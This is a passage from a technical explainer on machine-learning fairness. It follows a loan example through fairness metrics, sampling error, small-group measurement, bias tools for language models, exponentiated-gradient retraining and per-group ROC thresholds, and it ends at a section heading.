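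The average of a group's true and false positive rates is the share of the group that the lender would approve if half its members repaid. A difference of 0 between two groups' averages means that the lender would approve the same share of each if half of each group repaid, but the model can still be much less accurate for one of them.

Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* uses the same formula and describes values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the investment firm Fidelity's own library, defines "average odds" with one of the signs reversed, so the loan example comes to 0.10. But the gaps then cancel in other cases, such as when a model is simply stricter with group B. AIF360 also has a metric called the average odds error, which averages the absolute gaps so that they never cancel. In the statistical language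 R, yardstick's *Equalized odds* takes the largest gap, as Fairlearn does.

The table applies these formulas to three models. In the last column, the rates are 0.80 and 0.20 in group A and 0.70 and 0.10 in group B.

| Metric | Loan example | Coin toss for group B | Stricter with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference (AIF360, Holistic AI) | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Average odds (Fidelity) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
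| Average odds error (AIF360) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference (Fairlearn, yardstick) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds ratio (Fairlearn) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the code review *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support*, a contributor proposed adding an average to Fairlearn, and its developers noticed that AIF360's average lets gaps with opposite signs cancel. One of them was "very surprised" that AIF360 allowed this. They decided to offer the mean of the absolute gaps as an option and keep the larger gap as the default.

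### The choices inside a formula

A mean and a worst case can differ even when the gaps don't cancel. If the lender closed its false positive gap and left the other at 0.10, Fairlearn's default would still give 0.10, while the mean would fall to 0.05. One developer in that review pointed out that, in an average, a very low rate of one error can offset a very high rate of the other, and generally advises computing the two separately. Readers of a fairness report also benefit from seeing both gaps, because they can't recover them from the average.

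Ratios and differences also rank problems differently. The lender's true positive rates and false positive rates both differ by 0.10 between the groups. As a ratio, the false positive gap (0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67) looks much worse than the true positive gap (0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.88), because ratios magnify gaps between small rates.

So it matters which outcome the software counts as positive. Suppose a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another. The approval ratio is 0.95, which looks close to equal. The rejection ratio is 10% ÷ 5% = 2.0, so people in the second group are twice as likely to be refused. The difference is five percentage points for both approvals and rejections. Fairlearn would report the rejection ratio as 0.5, because it always divides the smaller rate by the larger.

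Users can make this choice without noticing. AIF360 treats the label 1 as positive unless the user specifies otherwise, so a lender whose records use 1 for "defaulted" gets metrics about loan defaults. MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, a function in the commercial package MATLAB, treats the second label in sorted order as positive, so the positive outcome is repayment if the lender's labels are "defaulted" and "repaid", but non-payment if they are "repaid" and "unpaid".

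Switching the positive outcome changes some criteria more than others. The equalized odds difference stays at 0.10 because the gaps in true and false positive rates swap. Equal opportunity now concerns people who would not repay. Predictive parity now compares the share of rejections that are correct, which is 73% in group A and 78% in group B, so a 25-point gap in group A's favour becomes a five-point gap in group B's favour.

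The words "false positive" can therefore refer to opposite groups of people in two reports on the same model. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the documentation for the open-source toolkit Guardian AI, classes a model as punitive if it flags loan applicants as high risk, and recommends equalising false positive rates. The recommendation in the earlier section was to equalise false negative rates for the lender, which counts approval as positive. Both rates measure how often applicants who would have repaid are refused.

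The last choice is what to compare a group's rate with. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. It can also compare each group's rate with the overall rate and take the largest gap. The lender approves 790 of 1,500 applicants, or 53%. Measured against that rate, group B's gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 and its ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.87. The overall rate is closer to group A's because group A makes up two-thirds of the applicants.

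With more than two groups, the choice of comparison can determine whether a toolkit reports any disparity. If there is also a group C of 500 applicants, and the lender approves 66% of them, Fairlearn's default gives a gap of 0.20, between B and C. MathWorks' function uses the most common group, A, as the reference and pools the others. B and C together have a selection rate of 56%, the same as A's, so the function returns a ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. Oracle's toolkit by default compares each group with the rest and averages the results, which would give a result in between.

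### Sampling error

All of these figures describe 1,500 particular applicants, and the lender wants to know how the model will treat the next ones. If the 1,500 are a random sample, the standard error of the selection-rate gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1000} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{500}} = 0.027$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.153 to −0.047. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of interval is valid for large groups.

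Zero is outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. On this sample the model passes at a tolerance of 0.15 and fails at 0.05, but the true gap could plausibly be slightly above 0.15 or slightly below 0.05. The interval for the ratio, about 0.74 to 0.92, includes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, the interval for the gap would run from −0.27 to 0.07, and the lender could not tell which group its model favours.

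Fairlearn estimates intervals by bootstrapping, which works for metrics that have no convenient formula. The software draws records at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It computes the metric on that dataset, repeats this many times, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* suggests that around 100 repetitions can be enough, and warns that more repetitions cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. If the lender's records cover only people who applied through one branch, the interval will be narrow and possibly wrong.

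The feature is off until the user sets the number of repetitions and the quantiles. The guide's worked example uses the quantiles 0.159 and 0.841, which cover the middle 68% of results. A 95% interval needs 0.025 and 0.975. Most of the practitioners Deng and colleagues observed copied code from documentation, so some users probably present the narrower interval as if it were the usual 95% one. For the loan gap, the 68% interval would run from −0.13 to −0.07.

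Bootstrapping Fairlearn's own difference metric can also mislead. The metric is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and the interval will almost always lie above zero even when the groups' true rates are equal. To find out whether zero is plausible, the lender has to use the signed gap, as in the calculation above.

An interval around a fairness gap doesn't determine what to do about it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, point out that a toolkit can report a four-point gap in true positive rates without showing whether that is enough evidence to intervene. Their method uses the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of relevant people in the group to recommend mitigation, more data, monitoring or no action. In their simulations, it reduced the average loss from decisions by 19% compared with acting on the gap alone. The reduction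 for a lender would depend on how serious it considers a false alarm relative to a missed problem.

### Small and intersecting groups

Combining attributes leaves few people in each group. If the lender divides group B's 500 applicants by two sexes and five age bands, the ten groups average 50 people, of whom about 20 would repay. A true positive rate of 0.70 measured on 20 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in each direction.

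Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* has an example with 18 records in six groups. The true positive rate is 0 in one group and 1 in another, the largest gap possible, but each figure depends on a single qualified person. Fairlearn's maintainers strongly suggest reporting the number of people in every group. The software returns no value for an empty group.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated when a group is too small for a test at the 5% level to detect that a model disadvantages it. If the model rejects half the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the test to detect a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Their method uses the large-sample interval when the group and the rest of the population each contain at least 30 approvals and 30 rejections. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation,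 which simulates many pairs of true rates that fit the data and takes the middle 95% of the gaps between them.

The test was compared with a fixed limit of 0.10 on the COMPAS data, using a model retrained on 20 random splits. For one small group, the fixed limit signalled a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test gave the same result every time. On US census data, the fixed limit also missed a small but statistically clear gap in a large group.

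*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same idea into a score that counts only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearest point in the interval. For the lender this is 0.047. With the same measured gap but a tenth of the data, it would be 0. That 0 would mean the lender has too few applicants to tell whether the model is fair, but a reader could mistake it for evidence of fairness. Tests like these favour the model when the data are inconclusive, which happens most often for the smallest groups.

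Taking the worst gap among many groups has the opposite problem. If a model is truly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and the sample contains 50 people from each, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 28 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured accuracy. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed by proof or simulation that this metric and five other common summaries of group differences exaggerate the true disparity. A model can therefore look less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands.

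They recommend measuring the variance of the groups' results instead, because its bias has a simple form. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups, which an analyst can estimate and subtract. Bootstrapping adds sampling noise a second time, so the analyst has to correct for that too. In 1,000 simulations of the 100 equal groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated a disparity in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

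A simpler remedy is to leave small groups out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are combined. Lum and colleagues warn that this exclusion can further marginalise people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) propose structured regression, which models results across groups together, and report reliable estimates even for very small groups. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the groups resemble each other, so they are least trustworthy when a combination of attributes has an effect of its own. The lender could also collect more data on the groups it cannot yet measure.

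### Language models

A lender that uses a language model to approve or reject applications can count the model's decisions in a confusion matrix and use the metrics above. When a model writes free text, there are no yes-or-no decisions to count, so measuring its bias requires a test set of prompts or sentences and often a scorer, such as a second model that rates how toxic each answer is. A high bias score may then come from the model, the test set or the scorer.

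FairLMs, a Python library (version 0.5.0, September 2026), covers all three. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 metrics, 14 methods for reducing bias and 14 diagnostics for datasets and scorers. Some metrics examine a model's internal representations, such as whether male names lie closer to career words and female names to family words. Another uses the probabilities a model assigns to words in pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. Others, including the equal-opportunity gap, assess behaviour on a task. The library stores the settings with every result. It can also measure a model before and after an attempt to reduce bias, but the user must make sure that both runs use the same test cases.

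The diagnostics do not run the language model at all, so a user can check a test set before measuring anything with it. One diagnostic compares the mix of groups in the data with a reference mix that the user must supply. Write $p_g$ for a group's share of the data and $q_g$ for its share of the reference. The diagnostic computes, with some smoothing,

$$\sum_g p_g \ln \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

which is zero when the two mixes match. With three records from one group and one from another, against an intended half-and-half split, it comes to about 0.13. FairLMs attaches a warning for tests that over-sample a group on purpose, since a mismatch there is no fault.

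A second diagnostic checks for stereotype leakage. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) defines this as a text collection's implicit associations between groups and traits or roles, such as "nurse" appearing with female pronouns. Eight more diagnostics examine how the test items were built, including whether they differ in meaning, grammar, length or sentence structure. If the stereotyped sentence in a pair is also shorter and more grammatical, a model may prefer it for those reasons. The library keeps the eight results separate and doesn't combine them into one score.

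The remaining four check the scorer. Three compare groups, one by average score, one by the share of scores past a cut-off that the user must choose, and one by the whole distribution of scores. The fourth compares the scores of paired texts that are meant to differ only in the identity they mention. In the documentation's example, changing the identity raises one score from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers another from 0.8 to 0.3. The average absolute change is 0.4, so the scorer is very sensitive to identity. The average score changes by only 0.1, because the two changes mostly cancel.

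A gap in average scores does not prove that the scorer is biased, since the texts about one group may really be more toxic. Comparing paired texts can separate the two explanations, but only if the texts in each pair differ in nothing but the group, which the software cannot check. FairLMs sets no pass mark for any of these checks. If the evidence for a check is missing, it marks the check as blocked or not applicable rather than returning a zero.

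## Retraining a model under a fairness constraint

A lender that finds an unacceptable gap can train a new model with the fairness criterion built in. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reductions method for doing this. The method works with almost any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each training record. Fairlearn implements it in its ExponentiatedGradient class, and AI Fairness 360 wraps Fairlearn's code.

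The method uses the sensitive attribute only during training, so a lender can decide on a loan without knowing the applicant's group, which it would need to know if it used a separate threshold for each group.

### The constrained problem

Suppose the lender chooses demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.01. Fairlearn compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate, so the problem is

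$$\min_{Q}\ \text{err}(Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) - P(\hat{Y}=1)\right| \le 0.01 \quad\text{for } g = A, B$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of wrong decisions, and $Q$ is a randomized classifier, which is a set of ordinary models with a probability attached to each. To decide a case, the software draws one model according to these probabilities and uses its answer. Mixing models this way can give a better combination of accuracy and fairness than any single model.

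Each absolute value stands for two inequalities, because a group's rate can be too high or too low, so two groups give four constraints. The lender's current model approves 52.7% of all applicants. Group A's approval rate is 3.3 percentage points above that and group B's is 6.7 points below, so the model violates two of the four constraints.

Write $\gamma_k(Q)$ for the left side of constraint $k$ and $c_k$ for its tolerance. The Lagrangian combines error and constraints in one expression by charging a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each unit of violation:

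$$L(Q,\lambda) = \text{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\left(\gamma_k(Q) - c_k\right)$$

The present model gets 350 of 1,500 decisions wrong, an error of 0.233. With the multiplier on group B's shortfall set to 1 and all others at zero, $L$ is 0.233 + (0.067 − 0.01) = 0.290. Suppose another model reduces the shortfall to 0.01 but makes three more mistakes per hundred applicants. Its $L$ is 0.263, so it is the better model. If the multiplier were 0.1, the present model would be better, with an $L$ of 0.239.

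### Raising prices and retraining

Nobody knows the right prices in advance. Agarwal and colleagues find them by treating the problem as a game between two players. One player sets the prices and tries to make $L$ large, while the other chooses a model and tries to make $L$ small. The prices may add up to no more than a cap, $B$. The game runs as follows:

1. All prices start equal. The charges for being too high and too low cancel out, so the learning algorithm trains an ordinary model.
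2. The software measures how far this model violates each constraint. It raises the price of every constraint that the model violates and lowers the others relative to them.
3. The new prices change what each decision costs, and the learning algorithm retrains on data weighted by those costs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither player could improve its position by more than a small amount, $\nu$, by departing from its average choice so far.
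5. The result is a randomized classifier made up of the models from all the rounds.

The price update in step 2 gives the algorithm its name, exponentiated gradient. Each constraint has a running total $\theta_k$, which starts at zero and grows by $\eta(\gamma_k - c_k)$ after each round, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The price is then

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

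For step 3, let $\lambda_g$ be the penalty weight on group $g$'s approval rate being too high minus the weight on its being too low, and let $p_g$ be the group's share of the records. Under demographic parity, each approval in group $g$ then receives a penalty of $\lambda_g/p_g - \sum_h \lambda_h$, where the sum is over all groups. With the starting values in an older copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* and the lender's present model as the first model, the second round would add a penalty of about 0.07 to each approval in group A and a reward of about 0.13 to each approval in group B.

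| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Group A, would not repay | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Group B, would repay | 1 | −0.13 | 1.13 |
| Group B, would not repay | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs, and the decision with the lower cost becomes the label. These weights shift emphasis in the same direction as the reweighing weights, which were 0.89, 1.17, 1.33 and 0.78. But reweighing sets its weights once and never checks the resulting decisions, while the reductions method keeps adjusting its weights. If the discount in group B exceeded 1, approval would have the lower cost even for applicants who will not repay, and the software would relabel those records as "approve".

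A later model may overshoot, for example by approving 52% of group A and 58% of group B. If the software uses it with probability 0.625 and the original model with probability 0.375, both groups have a selection rate of 53.5%. An applicant whom only the newer model would approve then has a 62.5% chance of a loan. Fairlearn makes a separate draw for each applicant, so two people with identical records can get different answers. Fixing the random seed makes a whole run repeatable but doesn't remove that difference.

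A lender that wants a single fixed model can use grid search, which trains a model at each of many penalty settings and keeps the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups and demographic parity, the search covers only one number, because the penalty added in one group determines the reduction in the other. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical.

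Repeated retraining also takes time. Delaney and colleagues timed Fairlearn's method on US census data with a model that takes 0.6 seconds to train once. The method took 20 seconds with two groups and 47 seconds with five. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance.

### One form for many definitions

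The game never uses the fact that the lender chose demographic parity. It only needs a list of averages to compare. Fairlearn's *Reductions*, the user guide to the method, writes each criterion as

$$\text{utility}_{a,e} = \text{utility}_e \quad\text{for every group } a \text{ and event } e$$

A utility is a number the software can compute for each decision, and an event is a set of people over whom it averages that number. Each group's average within an event must equal the average for everyone in the event.

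| Criterion | Utility | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 if approved | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | 1 if approved | People who would repay |
| Equal false positive rates | 1 if approved | People who would not repay |
| Equalized odds | 1 if approved | Repayers and non-repayers, separately |
| Equal error rates | 1 if the decision is wrong | All applicants |

In code, each row is one object. A developer can change the definition by replacing DemographicParity() with EqualizedOdds() and leave the rest of the program the same. AIF360 accepts either the object or its name as text. Fairlearn also lets users supply their own utilities or apply the constraint separately within bands of another feature, such as income. The guide advises caution with such bands, because past discrimination may have affected incomes too.

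Predictive parity does not fit this method because it compares averages over approved applicants, and who is approved depends on the model. The method needs each average to cover a set of people that stays the same whichever model it tries. Otherwise, the rate for a mixture of models may differ from the weighted average of their separate rates. For example, the present model approves 140 repayers and 90 others in group B, a precision of 61%, while a very strict model approves 30 repayers and 5 others, a precision of 86%. A lender that used each model half the time would approve 132.5 people on average, of whom 85 would repay. Its precision would be 64%, but the average of the two models' precisions is 73%. Calibration does not fit for the same reason.

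A fixed precision floor would fit Agarwal and colleagues' more general form of constraint. "At least 80% of approved applicants must repay" means that the number of approved repayers must be at least 0.8 times the number of approvals, and both quantities average correctly when classifiers are mixed. The lender could approximate predictive parity by requiring precision to fall within the same narrow range in both groups, but it would have to choose the range and write the constraint itself.

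The method can also take several definitions at once. If they contradict each other, no model satisfies them all and the guarantees become empty.

### What the tolerance limits

Fairlearn sets the tolerance to 0.01 if the user doesn't choose one. The tolerance limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups' rates can differ by up to 0.02. The gap can reach 0.02 only if the groups are the same size. In the loan example, group A has twice as many applicants as group B, so the overall rate is closer to group A's. If group B's rate is 0.01 below the overall rate, group A's is 0.005 above it, and the gap is 0.015.

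Fairlearn's user guide explains this, but a later passage on the same page describes the bound as a limit on the difference between the highest and lowest groups. A developer who relies on that passage may be puzzled when a model trained with a bound of 0.01 scores 0.015 on Fairlearn's own difference metric, which does compare the highest and lowest groups.

Ratio bounds work the same way, but with a larger effect. A ratio bound of 0.8 keeps each group's rate between 80% and 125% of the overall rate, so one group's rate can be as low as 64% of another's. To guarantee that each group's rate is at least 80% of every other group's, the user would have to set the bound at about 0.894, the square root of 0.8.

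The algorithm has a second setting, eps, which also defaults to 0.01 and has a similar description, "allowed fairness constraint violation". Since version 0.5.0, eps has controlled only the cap on the penalty weight for violations, which is 1/eps. A developer who passes eps=0.05 to loosen the constraint leaves the tolerance at 0.01 and lowers the cap from 100 to 20.

The cap, $B$, lets the algorithm exceed the tolerance slightly. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if some randomized classifier meets the constraints on the training data, the returned classifier exceeds each tolerance on that data by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. Error can never exceed 1, so when the penalty weight is at its cap, a violation much larger than $1/B$ would add a penalty greater than any possible reduction in error. A cap of 100 adds about 0.01 to the tolerance, so each group can be about 0.02 from the overall rate, even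 on the lender's training data.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns new people from the same population as the training data. Write $\hat{Q}$ for the classifier that the algorithm returns, and $Q^*$ for the most accurate randomized classifier that meets the constraints in the whole population. Let $n$ be the number of training records and $n_j$ the number that go into average $j$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that the learning algorithm can choose from. Its Rademacher complexity, $R_n(\mathcal{H})$, measures how well those models can fit purely random labels on $n$ records. If there are $J$ averages, then with probability at least $1-(J+1)\delta$,

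$$\text{err}(\hat{Q}) \le \text{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu + 4R_n(\mathcal{H}) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

$$\gamma_k(\hat{Q}) \le c_k + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + 2\varepsilon_k \quad\text{for every constraint } k$$

The last term is an allowance for sampling error. For the criteria in the table above, it adds up one expression for each of the two averages that the constraint compares:

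$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_{j}\left[\frac{2+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_j}} + 2R_{n_j}(\mathcal{H})\right]$$

The first inequality bounds the population error and the second bounds the population unfairness, both averaged over the random choice of model. For many kinds of model, $R_n(\mathcal{H})$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the statistical terms. The fairness bound depends on the size of each group. Under equalized odds, it depends on group B's 200 repayers, however many applicants group A has.

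At the lender's scale, the bound is too loose to use. For demographic parity at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon_k$ for group B is 0.25 even if the model class has no complexity. Group B's selection rate could be more than 50 percentage points below the overall rate without contradicting the theorem. The lender would need almost four million applicants, in the same proportions, to reduce the statistical part of the bound to one percentage point. The theorem also assumes that the lender loosens the training tolerance by $\varepsilon_k$ so that sampling noise does not rule out the best fair classifier. Fairlearn's default tolerance of 0.01 does not include this margin.

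With two groups, a cap of 100 and $\nu$ at 0.01, the theorem guarantees convergence within about 2.6 billion rounds, but Fairlearn stops after 50 by default. Real runs can finish much sooner than the bound. The run in AI Fairness 360's demonstration notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, needed 29 calls to the learning algorithm. The software records how close each run came to equilibrium, and a developer should check that figure before relying on even the training-data guarantee.

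So the theorem is a good reason to expect the method to work with enough data, but it does not show that a particular model satisfies the fairness constraint. To check that, the lender needs to test the model on data that was not used in training. The Seldonian Toolkit runs such a test, with a failure probability that the user specifies.

### Meeting the constraint only on the training data

Delaney and colleagues showed how much fairness results can differ between training data and new data. They used Fairlearn to enforce equal opportunity on three models with default settings, and compared the results with OxonFair's. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups. OxonFair's first column is for validation data, records held back from training and used to choose the thresholds.

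| Model and data | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census income | 0% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Random forest, census income | 0% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, heart attack complications | 0% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

All three models had memorised their training data and classified every record in it correctly. A model that makes no mistakes has a true positive rate of 1 in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. The algorithm therefore finds no violation, does not increase the penalty for one, and returns what is in effect an ordinary model. On new data the model does make mistakes, and their rate differs between groups. The theorem allows for this because a class of models that can fit any set of labels has a Rademacher complexity that never falls below one half, and the bound then permits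 a gap of any size.

A model that memorised the lender's data would not satisfy demographic parity, because it would approve each group at its base rate. The algorithm would measure a gap of 20 points in approval rates.

OxonFair avoids the problem by choosing its group thresholds on the validation data, where the trained model does make mistakes. Its test accuracy matched Fairlearn's on the census data and was two points lower on the medical data. Setting aside validation data leaves fewer records for training. The thresholds can also still fit chance patterns in a small validation set, which may be why the random forest's gap doubled on the test data.

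The comparison shows Fairlearn at its worst, because the default settings let these models memorise all the training data. Delaney and colleagues also created unfairness in the medical data by removing half of the men who had no complications. When they required at least 20 records in each final branch of a random forest's trees, error rates were similar on training and test data. A lender that prefers Fairlearn can restrict its model in the same way, and should compare the gaps between groups on training and test data before accepting the result.

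### Penalty and adversarial methods

Other retraining methods add a measure of unfairness to the quantity that the model minimises. For demographic parity, a simple version is

$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\left|\text{average score in A} - \text{average score in B}\right|$$

The weight $\beta$ plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in the reductions method, except that the user sets it and it stays fixed during training. The formula doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable, so the lender has to train models with several values of $\beta$, measure the gap for each and pick one. Some penalties use a broader measure of the statistical relationship between predictions and group, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can also detect nonlinear relationships.

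Adversarial methods replace the formula with a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to predict the outcome while making the second model less accurate. If the second model does no better than guessing, the first model's predictions may carry little information about the group, or the second model may be too simple or badly trained to detect it.

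*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods in 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, always with two groups. The HSIC penalty gave the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness, though it did less well on images. For most methods, a larger weight reliably produced a smaller gap, but the results of adversarial debiasing were scattered, and changing the weight did not control them. On tabular and image data, fairness fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, so the gap can depend on when training stops.

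Delaney and colleagues found similar weaknesses in tests on photographs of celebrities. For a group of inconsistently labelled attributes, adversarial training increased the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from 21.9 to 29.1 points, while OxonFair reduced it to 2.4. In a test on hate speech in tweets, a penalty for violating equal opportunity reduced the gap only from 21.4 to 13.2 points.

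One clear advantage of penalties is that they can handle criteria outside the reductions form. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) lists two penalties from the fairret library that can target equal precision. A lender that wants predictive parity and is willing to experiment with $\beta$ could use one of them.

### How the methods rank

In their original experiments on four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the alternatives on test data. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Adjusting a finished model's outputs removed the gap almost entirely but sometimes produced more errors.

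Later comparisons are less favourable. Defrance and colleagues tested ten methods on census data, with tasks that included predicting who has public health insurance, and recorded the best accuracy each method achieved within set limits on unfairness. When every group by sex, age and race had to have a selection rate within 30% of the overall rate, only exponentiated gradient and separate thresholds for each group had any setting that complied, with accuracies of 72.3% and 78.3% respectively. None of the penalty or adversarial methods met the limit.

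The constraint probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy to 72.3%. Exponentiated gradient had the same accuracy under a looser limit of 50%, where eight other methods reached at least 78.6%. If the constraint were the reason, loosening it should have recovered some accuracy. The cause may be how the benchmark combined the method with a neural network. Defrance and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, who found that retraining and data methods never achieve a better trade-off than group thresholds applied to the best available model. That comparison assumes that the decision-maker is allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

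Two benchmarks from 2026 rank retraining and data methods differently. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proposes a way to transform training data, but concedes that retraining has an advantage because it adjusts the model for accuracy and fairness together. It still argues for transforming the data, because an organisation can do this before releasing the data, without relying on the recipient's skill or good faith. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial records, generated to resemble real ones while protecting individuals' privacy. On these records, exponentiated gradient had the best balance among the retraining methods but corrected less unfairness than methods that change the data or the outputs, and grid search was unreliable. The lender has little reason to expect either ranking to hold on its own records, and would do better to test two or three methods on them.

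Most of these rankings measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. Defrance and colleagues checked the effect of such bias using rare data on 856 school pupils, which included both people's predictions of how each pupil would do and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions. Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when judged against those predictions, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods that had shown the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the actual results. If the lender's repayment records are distorted, for example because group B paid higher interest, the method that appears to lose the least accuracy may preserve the most distortion.

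## Setting separate decision thresholds for each group

A lender can also change the score an applicant needs without retraining its model. If it lowers the threshold for group B from 0.50 to 0.45, it approves more people in that group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, along with a method for finding thresholds that satisfy them. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer class implements this method.

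### Finding the thresholds on ROC curves

The method uses a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. The curve shows the group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. If the threshold is so high that nobody reaches it, both rates are 0. Both rise as the threshold falls, and they reach 1 when the lender approves everyone. A useless score gives a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a better score gives a curve further above that line. The lender's current threshold puts group A at (0.20, 0.80) and group B at (0.30, 0.70).

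For equal opportunity, the software works as follows:

1. It draws each group's curve from past records with known outcomes.
2. It picks a target true positive rate and finds the threshold at which each group reaches it.
3. It adds up the cost of the wrong approvals and wrong refusals at those thresholds.
4. It repeats this for other targets and keeps the cheapest.

If the curves are smooth, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because both groups must be at the same point on the plot, and their curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender approves everyone or nobody.

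Randomizing decisions makes other combinations of rates possible. If the lender uses one threshold for a random half of a group and a second threshold for the rest, the group's rates fall halfway between the two points on its curve. Deciding some applications by coin toss, regardless of score, moves the rates towards the diagonal. The software can therefore reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, and it picks the point with the lowest expected loss among those that every group can reach.

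Suppose the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, and all errors cost the same. The cheapest point that both groups can reach is then group B's present one. To bring group A there, the lender follows the model for a random two-thirds of group A's applicants and tosses a fair coin for the others:

$$TPR_A = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.80) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) = 0.70 \qquad FPR_A = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) = 0.30$$

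Equalized odds now holds exactly, and nothing has changed for group B. In group A, the lender approves 60 fewer repayers and 40 more non-repayers on average, so its total errors rise from 350 to 450. With the full scores, it would have more thresholds to choose from and might add fewer errors.

### The coin toss in Fairlearn's hospital example

Fairlearn's user guide applies the method to a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital. It first equalises true positive rates between women and men. Even equalising this one rate takes randomisation, because curves drawn from real data rise in steps that rarely line up. The rule flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and 37% of those who score between 0.096 and 0.110, chosen at random.

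The guide then enforces equalized odds across race, which takes far more randomization. For 44.5% of decisions on Asian patients, the rule ignores the score and predicts readmission with probability 0.511. For the rest it uses a threshold of 0.084 (92% of the time) or 0.066 (8%). An Asian patient who scores above both thresholds therefore gets a flag with probability

$$0.445 \times 0.511 + 0.555 \times 1 = 0.78$$

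A patient who scores below both still gets one with probability 0.445 × 0.511, or about 0.23. The same calculation for the other groups gives the figures below.

| Group, as labelled in the data | Decisions that ignore the score | Chance of a flag, score below both thresholds | Chance of no flag, score above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 31.1% | 16% | 15% |
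| African American | 10.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Caucasian | 7.1% | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a flag led to extra follow-up care, about a fifth of the Asian patients with the highest scores would miss it by chance. Another Asian patient with an identical record might receive it, and no doctor could give either of them a medical reason for the difference.

The model predicts best for Asian patients, whose ROC curve is the highest, so the rule ignores the score most often for them. A small group's curve may be high partly by luck, and the rule then discards good predictions to correct for noise. Fairlearn's maintainers warn that in some applications any random chance of a positive prediction is unacceptable.

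### When thresholds are the best available method

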